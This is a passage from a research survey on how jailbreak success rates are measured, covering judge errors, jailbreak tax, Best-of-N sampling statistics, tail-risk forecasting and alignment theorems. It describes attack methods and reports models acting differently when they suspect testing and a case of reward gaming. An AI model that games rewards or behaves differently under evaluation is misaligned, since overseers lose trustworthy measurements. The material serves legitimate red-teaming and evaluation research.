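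An attacker trained on this judge's verdicts would earn 49 of its first 67 rewards for harmless replies. Because these are rewarded as if they were real successes, training would make them more likely along with the 18 that are real. If alarming but useless text is easier to obtain than real help, the attacker will increasingly elicit that text instead. Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attacker similarly learned to set off a moderation filter without reaching its goals.

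Repeated sampling exploits a judge's errors even without training. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies 92% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines five attacks for this effect. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can sample up to 10,000 replies per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. Human ratings of the replies' harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks went on. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their own Best-of-N results by checking every apparent success by hand. Continuing to sample until the judge has flagged several replies to the same request takes less work, and makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

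### StrongREJECT and empty compliance

Early studies often counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic and found that GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge that scores how useful a reply would be to the attacker:

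$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model rates the reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. If a reply complies but has no useful content and is rated 1 on both, it gets a zero, the same as a refusal.

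Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge overestimated it by 0.01. HarmBench's classifier did about as well as StrongREJECT on this measure.

### How much attacks damage the answers

Souly and colleagues also suspected that the attacks made the answers worse. They tested this by sending disguised requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the plain versions, and by giving GPT-4o disguised versions of ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most.

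Harmful answers are hard to grade, even for experts. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If a model gets a share *b* right before it learns to refuse and *j* of the questions it answers after the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

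$$\frac{b-j}{b}$$

The tax is the share of a model's original ability that is lost under an attack, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and the refinement method PAIR was among the most damaging. Some attacks recovered nearly all of the original ability, so the refusal training can't have destroyed it.

This loss is much smaller in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode requests that the attack had encoded. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0%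 on a test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests by 40%, so jailbreaks may still impair stronger models on long projects.

Developers therefore can't rely on jailbroken frontier models giving poor answers. Lenient judges may also be less misleading as a result, because fewer of the replies that comply will lack useful content.

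### Judges facing new attacks and targets

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four judges the same 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench. One judge was HarmBench's trained classifier, and the other three were small chat models with a short grading instruction. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate each judge would report.

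| Judge | Recall | Precision | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. That lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but moves Qwen2.5-7B's 8% slightly further from the human figure, because that judge mostly errs by missing harmful replies. Precision also changes with the share of harmful replies. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in this set. With the same error rates and only 2% of replies harmful, its precision would be about 11%, although real tests contain many plain refusals, which are easier to recognise as harmless.

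The chat models were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless text around a harmful reply reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. A refusal sentence at the start was often enough. But the classifier changed 21 of 30 verdicts when Gao used its weights to compute a misleading ending. The chat models had at most 7 billion parameters and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well frontier models judge.

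Schwinn and colleagues found that trained judges did much worse. They collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight targets. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four judges did only slightly better than chance. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the same classifier was right on 88.3% of 400 human-labelled replies. The results probably differ because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, of which people considered just 22% harmful. That removed the easy refusals and kept the replies a judge is most likely to misclassify. Near-chance accuracy therefore understates how well the classifier performs across a whole test, but the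 flagged replies are the ones that researchers count as successes.

JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the best of the six judges in Mu's comparison. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one data set and 95.2% of another, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless replies. JADES's developers built the first data set, but a rival's developers built the second, so its lead probably doesn't come from a favourable choice of data.

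Adding judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge was usually wrong about a reply when all the other judges were. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models help with research misconduct, reports that two model judges agreed on 96.3% of verdicts. Three people who labelled a sample of 997 replies all agreed on only 88.3%. Model judges can therefore agree closely even when people disagree about what counts as a violation. Agreement was lowest for prompts that concealed their purpose, as many generated attacks do.

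### Judges in other languages

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies, mostly in South Asian languages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.63 across languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between people and a vote of model judges, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language. Judges that do well on a balanced sample like this can still be wrong about most of the replies they flag when harm is rare. If they mislabelled 6% of harmful replies and 6% of harmless ones, and only 2% of all replies were harmful, 24% of the replies they flagged would be harmful.

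Translating replies can also change a judge's verdict. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o rated 49.3% of one set of replies harmful in the original language and 58.7% after machine translation into English. For a second set, the rate rose only from 48.7% to 51.3%. A judge from another company flagged fewer replies than GPT-4o in every language tested.

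Some studies never compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* describes an Arabic evaluation that relied on GPT-4's agreement with people in English and checked none of GPT-4's Arabic verdicts.

### When two success rates can be compared

A fair comparison requires the same harmful requests, rule for success, budget, sampling settings and version of the target. Comparing two targets or two attacks also requires the judge's error rates to be similar for both. In Zhang and colleagues' test of five multi-turn attacks, for example, changing the budget or the judge changed the ranking.

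Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B and other models. The comparison did not keep the number of attempts equal. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests with about 50 attempts at each, while the undisguised requests were sent once each and succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each undisguised request 50 times with very random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the original 57-point gap therefore probably came from the extra attempts. The remaining 5-point gap is uncertain because their judge was slightly different.

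Some of the requests were also a problem because they were harmless, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

Even with identical budgets, a judge's errors can make equally safe targets look different. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two targets, A and B, truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly. If it detects 76% of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, A's measured attack success rate is 46%. If the figures for B are 90% and 30%, B's measured rate is 60%. There is evidence that judges' error rates do vary between targets. In Song and colleagues' human check of MultiBreak, GPT-4.1-mini agreed especially poorly with people on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. In another study,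 two judges often misclassified a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

### Whether imperfect judges still rank correctly

One defense of automated judges is that rankings matter more than exact rates. If a judge has the same error rates everywhere and flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, a higher true rate always gives a higher expected measured rate. In the first example, true rates of 2% and 4% would be measured as 6.7% and 8.4%. The order is preserved, but the twofold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.25.

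Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, provide data to test this reply. They ran five attacks on four targets with 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students sort the responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes. They compared seven existing judges with the students' verdicts. A widely used GPT-4 judge overestimated success by 27 points on average. The table averages their results over the four targets.

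| Attack | People | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | GPT-4 judge | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 17.5% | 30.0% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 83.9% |
| PAIR | 12.0% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| TAP | 11.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% | 30.4% | 63.0% |
| DeepInception | 8.8% | 18.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% | 52.4% |
| CodeChameleon | 5.8% | 6.8% | 29.8% | 37.6% | 90.9% |

StrongREJECT gives success rates roughly twice as high as human raters do, but it ranks the attacks in the same order. Human raters put CodeChameleon last, while the GPT-4 judge ranks it second and a search for refusal phrases ranks it first. CodeChameleon hides requests in code and encryption, which confused the weaker targets, so they often gave irrelevant or unhelpful answers without refusing. A judge's error rates may therefore not be equal across attacks when the attacks distort replies in different ways.

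Automated judging is more reliable for ranking targets. Averaged over the five attacks, all seven judges agreed with people that Vicuna and GPT-4o mini were the two weakest targets, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo and then Llama 2. Six of the judges have identical figures for PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4o mini, which looks like a copying error, but leaving PAIR out changes this result only for the judge that searches for refusal phrases. By the human labels, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on each of the two weakest targets, 8.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.9% on Llama 2, so only the gap between the weaker pair and the stronger pair was large. None of the four targets is recent, and a judge may not be able to separate two frontier models that both fail rarely.

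### Whether targets recognise the test

Even when a judge's verdicts are correct, they can mislead if the target model behaves differently because it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure whether models recognize tests. One counts how often a model, without being asked, mentions being tested. The other measures whether the model can tell test transcripts from records of real use, which came from institute staff's work with a coding agent. Researchers could use the same comparison to check whether generated attacks look realistic by mixing them with real users' messages.

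*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and safety benchmark. Holding 5,000 of a model's neurons at their usual values cut this to at most 1.4%. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, but the loss of remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of that drop, while the neurons' direct contribution to refusal explained about half. A model that mentions being tested and then refuses may therefore be refusing for other reasons.

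Models' suspicion that they are being tested could have a modest effect on measured safety. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes with visible reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of its suspicious episodes and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference and arose in one episode in five, the test would understate the unsafe rate by 3 points. But in one episode, the model guessed that the test required it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so.

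A model may suspect that it is being tested but choose not to say so, according to a scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect a test poorly predicted whether its behaviour changed, so a developer would have to measure both.

### What a report should disclose

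Wei and colleagues report that their system for detecting failures was 89% accurate. That figure alone isn't enough to tell how many of the flagged replies were false alarms. The judge in the first example was 94.9% accurate, but nearly three-quarters of the successes it reported were false.

Gao recommends checking the judge against human labels from the same data and trying to fool it before relying on it. Chouldechova and colleagues want error rates for each target and attack, and a clear definition of success. Combined with the problems above, their advice suggests that a report should give at least:

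- the harmful requests or their source, and why answering them would break the developer's rules
- the target's exact version, instructions, sampling settings and active safeguards
- the number of queries, turns, retries and restarts allowed, with success rates per attempt and per request
- the judge's version and instructions, and whether the attacker could learn from its verdicts
- the judge's recall and false-positive rate on human-labelled replies from the same experiment, for each target, attack and language
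- the success rate before and after correction for those errors, with the uncertainty in both
- the success rate of the unchanged requests with the same number of attempts
- how often the target mentioned that it might be in a test

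## What theory and statistics say about generated attacks

A success rate describes only the attacks that testers ran. Statistical methods can estimate the rate for attackers who make more attempts, and formal theory addresses whether training could ever remove all of a model's weaknesses. Both rely on assumptions that real attackers can violate.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

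$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Attackers who each make 1,000 attempts would average one success, but 37% would have none, while some would have more than one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to each of five open-weight models, 10,000 times per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, and with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of these results may be false positives, because the chance that a judge wrongly labels at least one response as harmful also grows with the number of samples.

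Applying the formula to an average *p* overestimates how many requests succeed whenever *p* varies between requests. If every request has a *p* of 1%, 63% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. If half have a *p* of 2% and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 1%, but only 43% succeed. The result is lower because extra attempts are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

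Estimating *p* separately for each request causes the opposite error. A request that fails 100 times gets an estimate of zero, although its true *p* may be 0.5%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to *n* attempts per request and predict the success rate after *N*:

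$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The fitted number *a* depends on how many requests have a *p* close to zero. If *a* is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that still fail, so a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts becomes 80% after 1,000.

On 159 HarmBench requests, using 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000 gave an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when each request was estimated separately. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes used in Best-of-N started behind ADV-LLM but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. However, under a beta curve no request has a *p* of exactly zero, so the formula always predicts 100% success given enough attempts, which would be wrong for a model that some requests can never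 break.

A developer may also want to know how reliably an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is *pᵏ*. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to work at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

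### What a test without failures proves

If a model fails with probability *p* on a randomly chosen prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the bound is therefore about 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar prompts. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound is also too low if the 3,000 prompts are variations on a few hundred seeds, since those aren't independent trials.

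The bound applies only to the distribution from which the prompts came. Suppose one phrase always breaks a model but appears in one prompt in a million. A random test of 3,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. The bound of 0.1% will be correct, but an attacker who finds the phrase will succeed every time. Small changes in wording can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to disguise them. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from 0.02% to 45%.

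Automated red-teaming has the reverse limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search that moves towards prompts that work can find severe failures but can no longer measure how common they are. The paper's method estimates this probability in steps. If 10% of random prompts pass a first threshold of severity, and 10% of prompts like those pass a higher one, a random prompt has a 1% chance of passing the higher threshold. The paper tests the method on overlong and repetitive replies rather than harmful ones, and its random prompts are not meant to resemble real use.

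Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled users' conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for one behaviour, a way of gaming the training reward called calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. The error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

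### Forecasting rare failures from the extreme tail

A test without failures can still contain warning signs, because some prompts come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what will happen with many more prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

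$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extending the line shows how high the worst prompt in a much larger set is likely to score. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

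In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and on a straight line it does so each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast *p* of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

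Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method.

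Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate without writing thousands of replies, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Angell and colleagues measure harmful replies directly with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but their method requires access to the model's weights. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe copy, sample from the copy, and weight the results. A harmful reply that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a reply.

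The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This was guaranteed in every validation because both sets came from randomly dividing one collection. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, but didn't test this. Their method can therefore estimate what a crowd repeating a known kind of attack would achieve, but not what GPT-Red would achieve after a few rounds of practice.

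### Wolf and colleagues' argument that rare behaviour can be drawn out

An adaptive attacker chooses the prompt, so the question is whether a dangerous prompt exists at all. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that one does for any model that meets four premises:

- Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
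- The model's probability for a whole text is a weighted average of two sources, a bad one with weight α and a good one with weight 1 − α. The weight α can be tiny but not zero.
- The bad source stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its next sentence has an average score of at most γ, which is below zero.
- The sources stay distinguishable. In text written by the bad source, each new sentence is typically more probable under the bad source than under the good one, by a factor of at least *e*^β.

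The attacker writes a prompt that resembles the bad source's text, and the model in effect works out which source is more likely to have written it. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the bad source are about

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

If α is one in a million and β is 2, the odds are roughly even after seven sentences and almost 500 to 1 after ten. Training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only three or four sentences. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of

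$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the average score of the next sentence to within ε of γ. In a conversation, the model's own safe replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker needs more text. This fits the finding that X-Teaming did better after dropping earlier messages.

The theorem depends mainly on its second and third premises. If a model writes a bad sentence at random one time in a million, regardless of what came before, no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because no fixed share of its texts comes from a source that stays bad. A model that can behave badly is therefore vulnerable in Wolf and colleagues' sense only if the behaviour belongs to a persistent pattern that a prompt can call up.

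Nobody can extract such a source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to show an unwanted trait such as disagreeableness. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model's replies bad after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. This supports the mechanism for personality traits in one old model, but the experiment didn't test whether the bad source stays bad after every prompt, or whether the mechanism also applies to dangerous technical help. The theorem doesn't cover filters that inspect the prompt, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model.

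### Self-RedTeam's theorem about equilibrium

Self-RedTeam, the self-play system in which one model both attacks and defends, comes with a more hopeful theorem. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker may send any prompt and the defender replies. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The theorem states that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt, and the proof is short:

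1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker already does as well as it can, so the score must be −1.
4. But the defender could refuse everything and score at least 0.
5. The defender could therefore do better by changing strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

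The proof assumes that the reply to each prompt is fixed, but language models usually generate replies partly at random. With random replies, the same argument proves only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If a good safe answer scores 1, a defender could reply unsafely to some prompt half the time and still average 0. The stronger conclusion holds again if safe replies never score more than 0, but then the defender has no reason to be helpful, and refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy.

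"Safe" here means whatever the judge accepts. If the judge misses a type of harmful answer, the defender can still give that type of answer at equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only the attacks that the game allows, so a guarantee from a game played with single text messages does not extend to images or long conversations.

The game that Liu and colleagues trained differs from the one in the theorem. The attacker has to rewrite seed requests, so it can't send any prompt it likes, and it earns a bonus for keeping their intent, so its gains no longer exactly match the defender's losses. The definition of equilibrium also requires that each player be able to change alone, which is impossible here because both roles share one set of weights. Training may never settle either, just as rock-paper-scissors players who keep adjusting to each other's latest move can cycle forever.

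Experiments suggest that training stopped well short of the equilibrium. WildJailbreak and DAN attacks still often worked on the defender trained with self-play and ordinary conversation. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would have resisted them all, except where the training judge would have accepted the harmful reply. Liu and colleagues say that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to achieve.

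### Why the two theorems are compatible

The two theorems describe different models, so they don't conflict, even though Wolf and colleagues seem to prove that some prompt will always work and Liu and colleagues that none will. If a model contains a source that stays bad, some prompt defeats it, so it can't be at Liu and colleagues' equilibrium. A defender that replies safely to every prompt contains no such source, which means that Wolf and colleagues' second and third premises can't both hold for it.

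The practical disagreement is about whether training can remove a behaviour or only make it rarer. With ordinary random sampling, a language model gives every possible sentence some probability, so training can't reduce a behaviour's probability to exactly zero. That alone doesn't prove Wolf and colleagues right, as the model with random bad sentences shows. The important question is whether prompts can still raise the probability after training.

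Researchers could test this by attacking successive versions of one model as its safety training continues. If Wolf and colleagues' account is right and β stays the same, each tenfold fall in α should lengthen the shortest working prompt by about the same number of sentences. But β may change. In their experiments, the estimated β was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.
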